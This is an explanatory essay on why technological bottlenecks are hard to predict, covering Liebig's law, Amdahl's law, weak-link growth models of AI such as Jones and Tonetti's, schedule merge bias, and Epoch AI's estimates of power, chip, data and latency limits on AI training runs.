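# Why technological bottlenecks are hard to predict, and what that means for forecasts of AI-enabled progress

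## What a bottleneck is and what a forecaster has to guess

A bottleneck, or binding constraint, is the input or step that, if eased, would speed up the whole system now. Most technology forecasts include a guess about one. Anyone who predicts cheap batteries or a new class of drugs by a certain date has assumed, often without saying so, that no scarce part or slow approval will delay them past that date.

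A small factory assembles pumps, each of which needs one motor, one metal casting and one slot on a test bench. The factory can get 100 motors, 140 castings and 120 test slots a week, so it ships 100 pumps, and more castings or test slots would not raise that number. If the manager finds a second supplier and gets 150 motors a week, output rises only to 120, because the test bench has become the limit. If she then expands the bench to 200 slots, output rises to 140, and castings become the limit. In total, she has added 50% more motors and 67% more test slots, and the factory ships 40% more pumps.

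Slack is spare capacity in an input that is not currently binding. In the first week the factory had slack of 40 castings and 20 test slots, so nobody there would have seen the test bench as a problem. Lead time is the time between deciding to add capacity and being able to use it. A new motor contract might take two weeks and a new test bench eighteen months, so a shortage of test slots could hold up pump production for much longer than a shortage of motors.

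Motors, castings and test slots are complements because the factory needs each of them, and more of one cannot fully replace another. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). In the pump factory σ is zero, since extra castings can't make up for a missing motor. Real factories can usually substitute to some degree. A manager short of test slots might test every second pump and accept more returns. But as long as σ is below 1, the scarce input still caps output, however much of everything else she buys. When σ is 1 or above, adding more of the plentiful input can raise output without limit.

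The same idea guides some advice to governments. In *Diagnostics Before Prescription*, the economist Rodrik argues that some constraints limit a poor country's growth more than others, so an adviser should find the most serious one before recommending reforms.

### Capacity, physics and permission

The motor shortage was a capacity limit: money and time could lift it. Other limits do not respond to money in the same way.

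A hard physical limit holds however much anyone spends, at least while the design stays the same. In the 1890s, carbon steel cutting tools kept their hardness only up to about 350°F, which limited heavy cuts in hard metal to 18 to 22 feet a minute. In 1900, Frederick W. Taylor and his associates brought tools made of a new alloy, high-speed steel, to the Paris Exposition. These tools showed no real softening up to about 1,100°F and cut at 80 to 100 feet a minute. Rosenberg (1969) tells this story in *The Direction of Technological Change* for another reason, but it also shows how the word "physical" can mislead, because the limit was real but applied to carbon steel and not to metal cutting in general. Many other limits that people call physical also apply only to one material or design. Some limits are not tied to a material or design in this way. Ripe wheat spoils within days whatever the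 farmer pays, and ten years of wear on an artificial hip takes ten years to observe, though a good substitute measure may shorten the wait.

An institutional limit comes from a rule, a permit or an organisation that will not act. One example is London's electricity supply early in the twentieth century, which the historian of technology Hughes (1991) describes in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*. Greater London had 65 electrical utilities running 70 generating stations, with 10 different frequencies and 32 voltage levels for transmission alone. Chicago by then had one consolidated system with a few large stations and low costs. A series of laws going back to 1882 held London back by keeping electricity supply inside the boundaries of local government. The engineers' professional body complained that those boundaries were "mostly of medieval ecclesiastical origin". An observer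 who looked only at the equipment might have wrongly blamed a shortage of good generators or good engineers. Hughes found no such shortage, since British stations were small but well designed and their owners could buy American and German machinery.

Different bottlenecks can all leave a country with too little electricity at too high a price, but they need different remedies, which take different amounts of time. A utility can buy a bigger generator with a known delivery date. Parliament might change a law in one session or leave it alone for decades, and a forecaster can't tell which from the price of turbines.

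### From soil to ships

The German agronomist Carl Sprengel gave one of the earliest clear statements of the idea in 1828, when he was trying to explain why salt worked as a fertiliser on some fields but not others. He reasoned that the fields where it failed either had enough salt already or lacked something else the crop needed. If a plant needs twelve substances, it will not grow when one is missing, and it will grow poorly when one is in short supply. The chemist Justus von Liebig published a fuller version in 1855, which became famous as Liebig's law of the minimum. *On the Origin of the Theory of Mineral Nutrition of Plants* (Van der Ploeg, Böhm and Kirkham, 1999) argues that Sprengel came first and proposes naming the law after both men. Liebig's version adds that in a soil already rich in minerals, more of the same minerals will not raise the yield, just as spare castings do not raise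 the pump factory's output.

The law describes real plants only moderately well. Tang and Riley (2021), in *Finding Liebig's law of the minimum*, used eight sets of growth data to compare it with two smoother models, in which both nutrients affect growth at the same time. For algae short of phosphorus and vitamin B12, all three models fitted about equally well. For a sedge, a grass and a cattail grown in pots with varying nitrogen and phosphorus, the law of the minimum fitted badly, apparently because the two nutrients were limiting growth together. Spijkerman, de Castro and Gaedke (2011), in *Independent Colimitation for Carbon Dioxide and Inorganic Phosphorus*, similarly found that a model with two separate limits acting at once described the growth of an alga short of both nutrients better than the law of the minimum did.

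So the pump factory is simpler than many real cases. When two inputs are about equally scarce, adding either one helps somewhat, and there is no single bottleneck. The shift from one limit to the next can then be gradual, and a forecaster who waits for a sudden stop may miss it.

A bigger difference between a field and an industry is that an industry has people who look for ways around its constraints. Rosenberg built his 1969 article on this. He asked why a firm's engineers work on one problem rather than another. The wish to save money can't explain the choice, because a firm gains from cutting any cost. His answer was that complex production creates technical imbalances, where one step improves faster than the steps around it, and that engineers work on the most restrictive constraint because it is obvious to them. The flying shuttle sped up weaving and left the weavers short of yarn.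 Inventors then sped up spinning until there was more yarn than the weavers could handle, which eventually led to the power loom.

High-speed steel set off a similar series of improvements. Existing lathes could not withstand the strain of cutting at the new speeds, so owners of the new tools could not get the full benefit from them. Over the following decade, builders redesigned the lathe almost completely, with heavier beds and stronger drives. Their search for ways to match speed to the new tools also led to gearboxes that let an operator change speed by shifting a lever, which was more than the steel strictly required.

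Sometimes the fix for a bottleneck already exists in another industry. In the early 1890s, bicycle makers had a new tool that shaped the outside of a wheel hub faster than their drills could bore the inside. They solved the problem with the oil-tube drill, which gunmakers had been using on barrels. It cooled its cutting edge and cleared away chips as it bored. A forecaster who studied only the bicycle industry could easily have overestimated how hard the bottleneck would be to fix.

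Constraints other than machines can also draw attention. Richard Roberts developed the self-acting spinning mule in 1825 after Manchester manufacturers, facing a strike by their skilled spinners, asked him for help. In *Apresentação*, an introduction to Rosenberg's article for Brazilian readers, Pelaez (2012) identifies four forces in the article that steer invention: technical bottlenecks, resistance from workers, threats to the supply of raw materials, and regulation.

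Rosenberg wrote that historical examples prove nothing on their own, and most of the ones he chose end with somebody solving the problem. One exception, in his footnotes, is armour. Armourers spent the sixteenth century trying to keep up with firearms, and by 1588 the duc de Guise had a suit that weighed over 100 pounds without the leg pieces. By the middle of the next century, infantry commonly wore a leather jerkin. Everyone could see the imbalance, but skilled people worked on it for decades and failed to correct it.

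Hughes called the lagging part of a growing system a "reverse salient". The image is of a military front that has advanced everywhere except along one stretch. His example in the 1991 essay is the ship's compass. From the middle of the nineteenth century, shipbuilders replaced wooden hulls with iron ones and later installed electric motors and lights. The iron and the motors' electromagnetic fields made magnetic compasses less accurate. Meanwhile, naval guns gained range, so a small compass error caused a large miss. Elmer Sperry and several other inventors developed the gyrocompass, which does not depend on magnetism, and had it in service by the eve of the First World War.

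The compass had not changed. It became the weak part because of improvements to the hull, the lighting and the guns that were unrelated to navigation. Someone listing the weak components of a wooden sailing ship could reasonably have left it off. The main idea that the reverse salient adds to Liebig's law is that, in a growing system, progress in some parts can make another part the next bottleneck.

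### Which, when, how hard and for how long

A useful forecast of a bottleneck has to specify which constraint will bind, when it will start to bind, how much it will hold back progress, and how long it will last. A prediction such as "chips will be the bottleneck" or "permits will be the bottleneck" specifies only which constraint will bind.

In the pump factory, whether the next constraint ever causes a shortage depends on how fast orders grow. Suppose motors are never a problem again, and orders start at 100 pumps a week. A consultant correctly names the test bench, which has 120 slots a week, as the next limit. A new bench takes 18 months to arrive. If orders grow by 10% a year, the bench fills up after about 23 months, so the manager has five months to decide, and there is no shortage if she orders in time. If orders grow by 40% a year, the bench fills up in six or seven months, and the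 factory then waits nearly a year for the new one, even if she ordered it at the start.

How much a bottleneck limits output depends mostly on how easily something else can substitute for the limited step. If customers will accept pumps tested in batches, a factory whose test bench is full will have some returns and lose some of its reputation. If they insist on a certificate for every pump, it will lose every order above 120.

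A bottleneck's duration is probably the easiest thing to get wrong, because the lead time gives only a minimum. Before the lead time begins, somebody has to notice the shortage, believe that demand will last long enough to repay the investment, and have permission to build. Lathe makers needed roughly a decade to catch up with high-speed steel. Compass problems grew over half a century as ships changed, until the gyrocompass ended them. London's electricity laws were still an obstacle decades after they were passed.

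Even a good forecaster will have trouble getting all four right. If the chances were independent, someone with a 70% chance of getting each one right would get all four right about 24% of the time. They are not independent, since a person who names the wrong constraint is unlikely to get the rest right, but the figure roughly shows why a forecast can be sensible at every step and still be wrong.

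### If thinking becomes abundant

AI systems now do a growing share of the work that used to need a trained person's thought, such as writing software or working through a design. If that kind of thinking becomes cheap and nearly unlimited, what will set the pace of progress?

Liebig's law suggests that once thinking is plentiful, more of it does little good, because other inputs limit output. Free design work, for example, would not help the factory make more pumps this week. AI also has scarce inputs of its own, such as processors, memory chips and electricity.

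Rosenberg's history supports the opposite view, because people remove constraints by thinking. A thousand free engineers might redesign the pump so that it needs no casting, find a test that takes half the time, or notice that another trade solved the problem years ago. They would have more trouble with a licensing office that handles forty applications a year, or with a customer who wants ten years of wear data. How much AI speeds up progress therefore depends on which limits remain after the thinking is done, and on how many of those more thinking can ease.

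## How one slow input caps the gain from speeding up the rest

Suppose an engineer at a pump factory needs ten weeks to develop a new model. She spends nine weeks on drawings and calculations and one week testing a prototype. If AI makes the desk work ten times as fast, the nine weeks shrink to 0.9, but the test still takes one. The new pump is ready in 1.9 weeks, about 5.3 times as fast as before. Even if the desk work took no time, the test would still take a week, so AI could not make her more than ten times as fast without shortening the test.

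Gene Amdahl, a computer architect at IBM, made this argument in 1967 about machines with many processors. Some part of almost every program has to run one step after another, and extra processors do nothing for it. Amdahl's law needs two numbers: s, the share of the original time that speeds up, and k, the factor by which it does. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, the faster part now takes s/k and the rest still takes 1 − s. The whole therefore becomes

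1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

times faster. With s at 0.9, the gain is 5.3 for k = 10 and 9.2 for k = 100, and it never exceeds 10. The ceiling is always 1/(1 − s).

Speeding up the fast part further eventually adds very little. Once the engineer's desk work is a hundred times faster, doubling its speed again raises her overall gain only from 9.2 to 9.6. Shortening the test to half a week instead would raise it to 17.

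The ceiling on the overall speedup also depends heavily on how much slow work is left. It is 10 times if AI can speed up 90% of a job, 20 times at 95% and 100 times at 99%. A forecaster who expects AI to handle "90 to 99 percent" of a job is therefore allowing for a tenfold range in the ceiling, probably without realizing it. Few people know the remaining share that precisely, because they had little reason to measure it when the rest of the job was also slow.

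The law assumes that the steps happen in sequence and that the job stays the same. An engineer whose drawings take no time to produce might test three designs at once, or use simulations to skip most tests. Either would change the share of time spent on testing, so the old ceiling would no longer apply.

### When one bad link spoils the product

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer published a model that applies similar reasoning to quality. He named it after the O-rings, the rubber seals whose failure in cold weather destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the model, making a product takes several tasks, and a worker's skill is roughly the chance that a task goes right. Because one failed task can ruin the product, output depends on those chances multiplied together. Suppose nine tasks each go right 95% of the time and a tenth goes right half the time. The product then works 32%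 of the time. If machines make the nine tasks perfect, it works 50% of the time, and any further improvement has to come from the tenth. Economists use the term "weak link" for a poorly performing task like this one, which holds down the output of a process made of complementary tasks.

The tenth task also becomes more valuable as the others improve. Raising its success rate from 50% to 60% adds six percentage points to the chance of a working product before the machines arrive, and ten points afterwards. The growth economist Charles Jones uses this to explain why radiologists did not disappear. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them, yet there are now more radiologists, and they earn more. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) also warns that when a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, damage to one link does great harm.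 He therefore thinks weak links may slow AI's benefits and speed up its harms, for example if someone uses an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system.

### What the elasticity of substitution does to the ceiling

Most real processes leave some room to work around a weak link, and the size of the gain depends on how much. Economists usually represent this with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function, a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. "Constant" means that σ stays the same whatever the amounts. For two equally weighted inputs A and B, the formula is

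output = (½·A^(−p) + ½·B^(−p))^(−1/p), where p = (1 − σ)/σ.

At σ = 0.5, p equals 1 and output simplifies to 1/(0.5/A + 0.5/B). When A and B are both 1, output is 1. If A stays at 1, raising B to 10 increases output to 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8, and raising B to 100 increases it to about 1.98. As B grows without limit, its term shrinks toward zero and output approaches 2.

For any σ below 1, the same step gives a ceiling of 2^(σ/(1−σ)), which is 4 when σ is 0.67 and 32 when σ is 0.83. At σ = 1 there is no ceiling.

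Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, derive the gain from making an input unlimited when it has any share of costs, not just half. If an input starts with a share s of total costs and becomes unlimited while everything else stays fixed, output grows by a factor of (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ)). At σ = 0.5 this is 1/(1 − s), the same ceiling as in Amdahl's law. The table shows the factor for three cost shares.

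| σ | Input is 2% of costs | Input is a third of costs | Input is half of costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 | 1.11 | 1.19 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 1.04 | 2.25 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 1.11 | 7.6 | 32 |

Changing σ from 0.5 to 0.83 turns a doubling of output into a 32-fold increase, though the same difference would hardly matter in many economic questions. Errors in σ matter mainly when σ is high. A forecaster who uses 0.3 when the true value is 0.2 makes a small mistake, because the ceiling on output is low either way.

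Economists have to estimate σ from ordinary changes in wages, prices and quantities. Forecasters then apply it to a case where one input becomes almost free, which is far outside the range of those data. For AI research, published estimates fall on both sides of 1.

### Unlimited software

In slides presented in May 2026, Jones considers what would happen if the United States had infinite software today. Software is about 2% of GDP, so the country would be about 2% richer. A restaurant with free software would still need a kitchen, cooks and tables. It would save what it now pays for its booking system, and perhaps waste less food.

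The 2% result assumes σ = 0.5. At the value of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer, the gain is less than 1%. The result also depends on what counts as software. They support their figure for software's share with the output of the publishing industry, which includes software firms but leaves out the programmers who write a bank's or a hospital's own systems. A broader count might double or triple the share, but the gain would still be a few percent unless σ were close to 1.

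Automating all cognitive work has a larger effect, though still smaller than most people would guess. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a Conversable Economist blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, reports one of Jones's calculations. In it, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19%. That matches a σ of 0.2 in the table. Jones and Tonetti's March draft assumes instead that cognitive work is a third of GDP and that σ is 0.3, but the result is almost the same by coincidence.

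Jones and Tonetti base their low estimate of σ partly on research into how easily machines replace workers in general. One review of many studies gives an elasticity of 0.3, and two recent papers find values between 0.4 and 0.7. Those figures include the effect of firms handing whole tasks over to machines, so Jones and Tonetti treat them as an upper limit on σ between tasks.

Their other evidence comes from computers. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have shifted their spending towards it as it got cheaper, and its share of income would have grown. The share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com years of the late 1990s, but it has since fallen to 3.0%. The fall fits a σ below 1. Computing was also getting cheaper during the earlier rise, which shows that the share also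 depends on how many new uses people find.

The longer record also supports this, though less clearly. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, while electrification, the car, antibiotics and the internet arrived. Conversable Economist suggests that all of those inventions may have been needed just to keep growth at 2%. But none of them could do a researcher's thinking, so the record is weak evidence about how a machine that can would affect growth. Jones himself calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, and he expects AI to change the world far more in thirty years than the internet did.

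### Jones and Tonetti's task model

The software example assumes in advance which tasks become free. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines take over tasks gradually. Output depends on a large set of tasks, such as tilling soil or installing a windscreen, with a σ of 0.3 between them. Within each task, a machine and a worker are perfect substitutes, so the firm automates the task when the machine becomes cheaper than the worker.

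When a machine takes over a task from a person, the two cost the same at that moment, so the switch itself adds nothing to growth. The benefit comes later, because the machine keeps improving faster than a person would have. Tractors that at first plough a field for the same money as a man with a horse may do it for half as much twenty years later. But if farmers used ever better tractors and still picked everything by hand, the picking would soon limit the harvest. Growth therefore needs both better machines and a steady supply of new tasks for them to take over.

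No statistical office records what fraction of tasks machines perform, so Jones and Tonetti asked a ChatGPT research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how automated each one was in each decade. By those estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in US private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. That implies machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

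They combined these ratings with official productivity data and assumed that firms tend to automate the tasks with high labour costs first. They found that machines had improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people had at theirs. They also estimated that if machines had kept improving but had never taken on a task that people still did in 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity by 2023. This is the growth that extra workers and equipment cannot account for.

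Jones and Tonetti call the ChatGPT step "heroic", and their result depends heavily on it. When they halve the pace of automation that ChatGPT reported in one check, the lower limit on the machines' yearly advantage drops from 3.6 points to 0.1. If ChatGPT overestimated how much of the economy runs without people, most of the historical finding could disappear.

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to their model. A fixed share of output pays for research, which produces ideas that improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks, including some in research, and this raises output, which pays for more research. They call this loop a flywheel and simulate it at two speeds. In the slow run, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in private business since 1950. In the fast run, the gap is 9.5 points a year throughout the economy,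 as it was in the computer sector from 1987 to 2017.

In the March 2026 draft, growth in the slow run rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Average income in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the fast run, growth starts at 4.2% a year, passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income in that run becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. No real economy can have infinite income, so the date is best read as the point where the equations stop being useful.

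In Jones's newer slides, from May, income in the slow run is 4%, 15% and 38% above the old trend at three successive dates, up from 3%, 13% and 35% in the March draft. Growth in the fast run reaches 13% a year, and a critical blog post, Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), gives the date as 2040. The post also gives σ as 0.2 in the version it discusses. An older copy of Jones and Tonetti put output 19% above trend in 2060, so that estimate fell and then rose within a few months. The March draft says on its first page that the numbers may change.

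For each speed, they tried different assumptions about the last few tasks. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls back towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which the model assumes people improve. If machines can do everything, growth explodes. In the slow run, these two futures look the same for the next 75 years. On those assumptions, whether some jobs will stay human forever matters much less for forecasting the next few decades than how fast machines take over the many tasks before the last few.

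Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the flywheel with one number, Φ (phi). Growth settles at a steady rate if Φ is below 1 and explodes if it is above 1. Φ is 2.06 in the fast run and 0.95 in the slow run, which puts the slow run close to the threshold. Growth in the slow run would eventually reach 19% a year, but weak links make the climb extremely slow.

Their rough formula also shows that Φ depends more on the pace of automation than on σ. Lowering σ from 0.3 to 0.2 reduces Φ from about 1.0 to 0.9, while raising the share of human tasks that machines take over each year from 1.7% to 4% doubles Φ.

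### Where the disagreements come from

AI researchers and company leaders often expect large effects on growth within years, while economists publish figures like 4% more output by 2040. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of that gap to weak links. But people can accept that weak links exist and still disagree about how much they matter.

One reason is that automation frees workers to do something else. In their 2023 review *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu count a burst of automation as a source of very fast growth in itself, even if it doesn't cover every task. They find explosive growth plausible but think high confidence in it is unwarranted.

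The size of such a burst depends on where the displaced workers go. In Jones and Tonetti's example of cognitive work, machines take over half of all labour and output rises by 19%, with everything else held fixed. If the displaced analysts and programmers instead move into the remaining jobs and do them as well as the people already there, labour in those jobs doubles and the same equations give a gain of 48%.

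Whether displaced workers change tasks matters more as automation spreads. Suppose people do all the work in an economy and are spread evenly over equally important tasks. Machines then make 95% of those tasks free. With σ at 0.3, output rises 3.6 times if the displaced workers don't move to other tasks, and 72 times if they all move to the remaining 5%. Over twenty years, that is growth of under 7% a year in the first case and about 24% in the second. Few programmers could become good electricians or nurses that quickly, so the second figure is an upper limit. Still, the software and cognitive-work examples keep workers in place, which makes weak links look more limiting than they are in Jones and Tonetti's simulations, where workers move.

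Amdahl's law already includes this kind of move. The engineer's tenfold ceiling assumes that she spends her nine free weeks developing more pumps, so she would need the test bench every week instead of one week in ten. If other teams have booked it, her gain is much smaller.

Economists also disagree about which tasks are essential. In Jones and Tonetti's model, every task is essential because the low σ applies to all of them. Pascual Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from accessory work, which need not. In his analysis, once computers can do all the bottleneck work, output can grow in step with computing power even if people still do some accessory work.

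Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for several decades, including rewiring a renovated building, caring for a dementia patient through a confused night and playing professional sport. Electrical work is plausibly a bottleneck, since new factories and laboratories need wiring. Professional sport is probably accessory, because an economy could produce ten times as much energy, housing and medicine with the same number of footballers. Care is harder to classify, because a country could expand its industry without more night nurses, but its people might not feel ten times richer. On Restrepo's view, the 3% of tasks that machines never learn would hold back growth only if some of them were bottlenecks.

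Jones and Tonetti also cite several researchers, including Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, who have shown that explosive growth is possible when AI automates research as well as production. The main assumption is about how quickly ideas get harder to find. Normally each new idea takes more effort than the last, so research has to expand just to keep progress steady. When AI does the research, its discoveries can supply the extra effort, and progress may outpace the growing difficulty.

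That argument does not need a high σ. Jones and Tonetti's fast run explodes even with σ at 0.3, though weak links slow the explosion so that it takes about 40 years. A strong enough feedback loop can therefore overcome weak links if machines eventually learn to do the slow tasks, but it stalls if they never do.

The elasticity may also change over time. *AI and Scale* (2026), a study of automation by computer vision, includes the fixed cost of training a system, which a firm recovers only if it has enough of the same work for the system to do. As automation spreads in that model, the elasticity between labour and AI falls from above 1 to below 1. This elasticity differs from Jones and Tonetti's σ, which applies between tasks. But the result suggests that measurements from the first firms to adopt AI could overstate how easily AI and labour will substitute for each other later.

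The sharpest dispute is over how fast the economy will grow. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% a year by 2040, more than twice the figure in Jones's fast run, and attributes Jones's slow growth almost entirely to his low σ. The two runs in the March draft suggest otherwise, because they share the same σ and differ mainly in how fast machines improve. One run has 2.5% growth in 2075, while the other reaches infinite income before 2060.

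The post mostly argues that AI will advance faster than Jones assumes. Its author expects robots that can do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030, while Jones's slower assumptions imply the 2040s or later. The post argues that Jones's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show what general-purpose AI can do. As evidence, it cites two papers on robot dexterity and measurements by the research group METR showing that AI systems can complete increasingly long tasks.

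The complaint about the data is fair, since data that end in 2023 can't show a later break in the trend. The robot forecast has less support, because METR's measurements mostly cover software and other computer work, and the post simply claims that the pattern will carry over to physical tasks. Even if robots learn quickly, they still need motors, hands and a factory to build them.

Even this critic expects weak links after 2030, but expects most of them to involve limits such as energy and no longer human labour. If so, a forecast based on how fast machines replace people could get that rate right and still miss the next constraint.

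## Why a full list of constraints does not show which will bind

A forecaster who tries to list every constraint, estimates how much progress each will allow, and plans on the lowest estimate will usually be too optimistic, even if the list is complete and every estimate is right on average.

Suppose the manager of the pump factory is planning next year's output. She is equally likely to get 80 or 120 motors a week, and equally likely to get 90 or 130 castings. The averages are 100 and 110, so she names motors as the bottleneck and plans on 100 pumps a week. In the four equally likely combinations, the factory ships 80, 80, 90 and 120 pumps, an average of 92.5. Motors are the limit in three of the four cases, so she correctly named the most likely bottleneck but still planned on too many pumps.

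If the test bench's capacity is also uncertain, at either 100 or 140 slots a week, average output falls to 90. The bench averages 120 slots and limits output in only one case in eight, but that is enough to lower the average.

When several limits are uncertain, the expected value of the lowest one is at most the smallest of their expected values. The factory can never ship more pumps than it has motors, so its average output can't exceed its average motor supply. Average output is lower than that if something else sometimes runs short first.

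If a product needs ten parts and each has an independent 90% chance of arriving on time, there is a 65% chance that at least one will be late. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident that some part will be late, but any part she names has only a 10% chance of being late.

### Merge bias and the criticality index

Project planners call this effect merge bias, because it arises where parallel lines of work merge. The US Government Accountability Office's guidance *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* gives the example of a building whose electrical and plumbing tests each have a 60% chance of finishing on time. The chance that both finish on time is only 36%, and a third test with the same odds lowers it to 22%.

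The guidance also describes a Coast Guard cutter built by Northrop Grumman. In February 2011 the schedule had 3,920 activities left. The company's officials were most worried about the preliminary delivery milestone, which had 57 activities converging on it and was already five days behind. A programme review two months earlier had identified a single risk. Nobody had run a schedule risk analysis, because the contract did not require one. If each of the 57 activities had an independent 99% chance of being on time, the milestone would have had a 56% chance of being on time, and at 95% each, the chance would have been 5%.

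The number of converging paths can exaggerate the danger, though. GAO's *Path Convergence* notes that convergence may not be an immediate problem if many of the paths have plenty of time to spare.

Planners who look only at the longest path miss merge bias. One common method, PERT, estimates a project's length from the average durations along that path. The Project Management Institute's *Project schedule risk analysis* warns against using PERT for risk analysis when a schedule has parallel paths, as almost all real schedules do. *Schedule Risk Analysis Simplified*, also published by the institute, adds that a shorter path can carry more risk than the longest one. Suppose a building needs wiring and a permit, and work on both proceeds in parallel. The wiring always takes 17 weeks, while the permit usually takes 14 weeks but takes 24 one time in four. The permit averages 16.5 weeks, so the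 wiring seems to be the constraint and 17 weeks seems a safe plan. But the building isn't finished until both are done, which takes 18.75 weeks on average.

Planners can measure this with a criticality index. They simulate the project many times with random durations and count how often each activity is on the critical path, the chain of activities that sets the finish date. In the example, the wiring has an index of 75% and the permit 25%. The index gives every candidate a probability, which is more useful than naming one bottleneck. But an activity can have a high index just because it shares a path with something risky, as GAO's *Prioritizing Risks* points out.

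To find out which risks matter, GAO recommends removing them from the simulation one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal saves the most days. In its example of building a house, planners want a finish date that they have an 80% chance of meeting. Removing the risk of an incomplete design brings that date forward by 22 days, and removing the second risk saves another 9. Removing the third, a shortage of materials, saves 6 days, and removing the fourth, a contractor who performs poorly, saves 7. Removing the contractor risk could not have saved more than 6 days while the shortage risk remained, or GAO would have removed it third.

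### Four limits on AI training

An online calculator from Stanford applies Liebig's law of the minimum to AI. It takes yearly growth rates for chip production (45%), network connections (35%), memory bandwidth (28%) and energy (15%), and assumes that the supply of computing grows at the lowest of these rates. Energy is therefore the bottleneck, but if a user raises its growth rate to 50%, memory bandwidth becomes the bottleneck instead.

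The calculator's page describes it as a teaching toy and warns that in reality the inputs depend on each other. The calculator also ignores slack, so the slowest-growing input may not be the one that binds. Because it uses a single number for each input, it can't show how likely its answer is to be wrong.

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. In August 2024, the research group Epoch AI published estimated ranges for how large a training run could be by 2030, considering four limits. The size of a run is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2e25 FLOP, or 2 followed by 25 zeros.

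For power, Epoch started with about 40 gigawatts (GW) of US data-centre capacity and projected about 90 GW by 2030. Uses other than AI would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI, of which one company might devote 8 GW to a single training run. Allowing for uncertainty, Epoch estimated that the run could have between 2 and 45 GW. The estimate is sensitive to total capacity because the power left for AI is calculated by subtracting other uses from the total. If the total reached 80 GW instead of 90 and other uses still took 60, the amount left for AI would fall by a third.

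The chip limit depended mainly on two manufacturing inputs: advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory dies into one AI chip, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside the processor. Epoch expected production of AI processors to grow 30% to 100% a year.

Epoch's estimate for data was the least certain, partly because nobody knows how much a model learns from an image compared with text. It assumed that one image was worth between 2 and 290 tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. The last limit, latency, comes from the time chips need to pass results to each other. Training processes batches of data in sequence, so a run with too many batches could not finish in a reasonable time.

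Epoch expected power to bind first, followed by chips. It concluded that training runs of about 2e29 FLOP, 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be possible.

Epoch gives its ranges as 80% confidence intervals, which can be used to estimate roughly how likely power is to be the first limit reached. This calculation, which is not Epoch's own, assumes that the four limits are independent and that each is log-normal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The median for power is then 2e29, and a limit ten times higher is as likely as one ten times lower.

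| Limit | 80% range (FLOP) | Median (FLOP) | Chance of binding first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 2e28 to 2e30 | 2e29 | 59% |
| Chips | 1e29 to 5e30 | 7e29 | 23% |
| Data | 6e28 to 2e32 | 3.5e30 | 17% |
| Latency | 3e30 to 1e32 | 1.7e31 | under 1% |

Power is easily the best single guess for which limit will bind, but that guess is wrong about 40% of the time. The median of the smallest limit is about 1e29, half the median for power alone. On these assumptions, there is about a 32% chance that all four limits allow a run of 2e29.

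The median for the data limit is 17 times the median for the power limit, so a forecaster who ranked the limits by their medians might ignore data. But data still binds first in about one case in six, because its range is so wide that a low value is quite possible. Removing the power limit would raise the overall median to about 4e29, which is still below the median for chips because data would sometimes bind before chips did.

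Independence is a strong assumption, and shared causes weaken the effect. Suppose a good year for the economy brings the pump factory 120 motors and 130 castings, while a bad year brings 80 and 90. Average output is then 100 pumps, as the manager planned, because motors are the limit in both years. Similarly, ten parts that arrive on one ship are either all on time or all late, so the chance that all ten are on time is 90%, rather than the 35% it would be if they arrived independently.

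AI's limits also share causes. Epoch's model includes a correlation of 0.5 between growth in data-centre power and growth in chip production, because companies that invest heavily in chips will probably also invest in power. The estimates of both limits also depend on how long a training run lasts and how much of the industry's equipment one company holds. If all four limits were perfectly correlated, power would bind first about 98% of the time, and the median of the lowest limit would return to 2e29. The truth is probably between that case and independence.

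The effect is stronger when more of one input means less of another, as is the case for some inputs. If the factory got more castings only in years when it got fewer motors, its average output would be 85 pumps. Epoch notes that much of the growth in HBM in 2024 came from production capacity that manufacturers diverted from ordinary memory chips.

The power range also assumes that nobody builds much more than utilities and analysts had forecast. Epoch made that assumption to be conservative, and thought that power might be easier to expand than chip manufacturing, given three to five years of planning. Power could therefore be the first limit to ease even if it is the first to bind. But the calculation includes only the four limits that Epoch studied, and adding a missing one, such as a scarce electrical component, could lower the minimum but not raise it. No single shortage since then can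 show whether 59% was a good estimate, because even if it was exactly right, chips or data would bind first in many cases.

### Yeast with extra enzymes

Biologists have picked the wrong bottleneck even though they can alter a living cell and watch what happens, whereas forecasters have to guess about the future.

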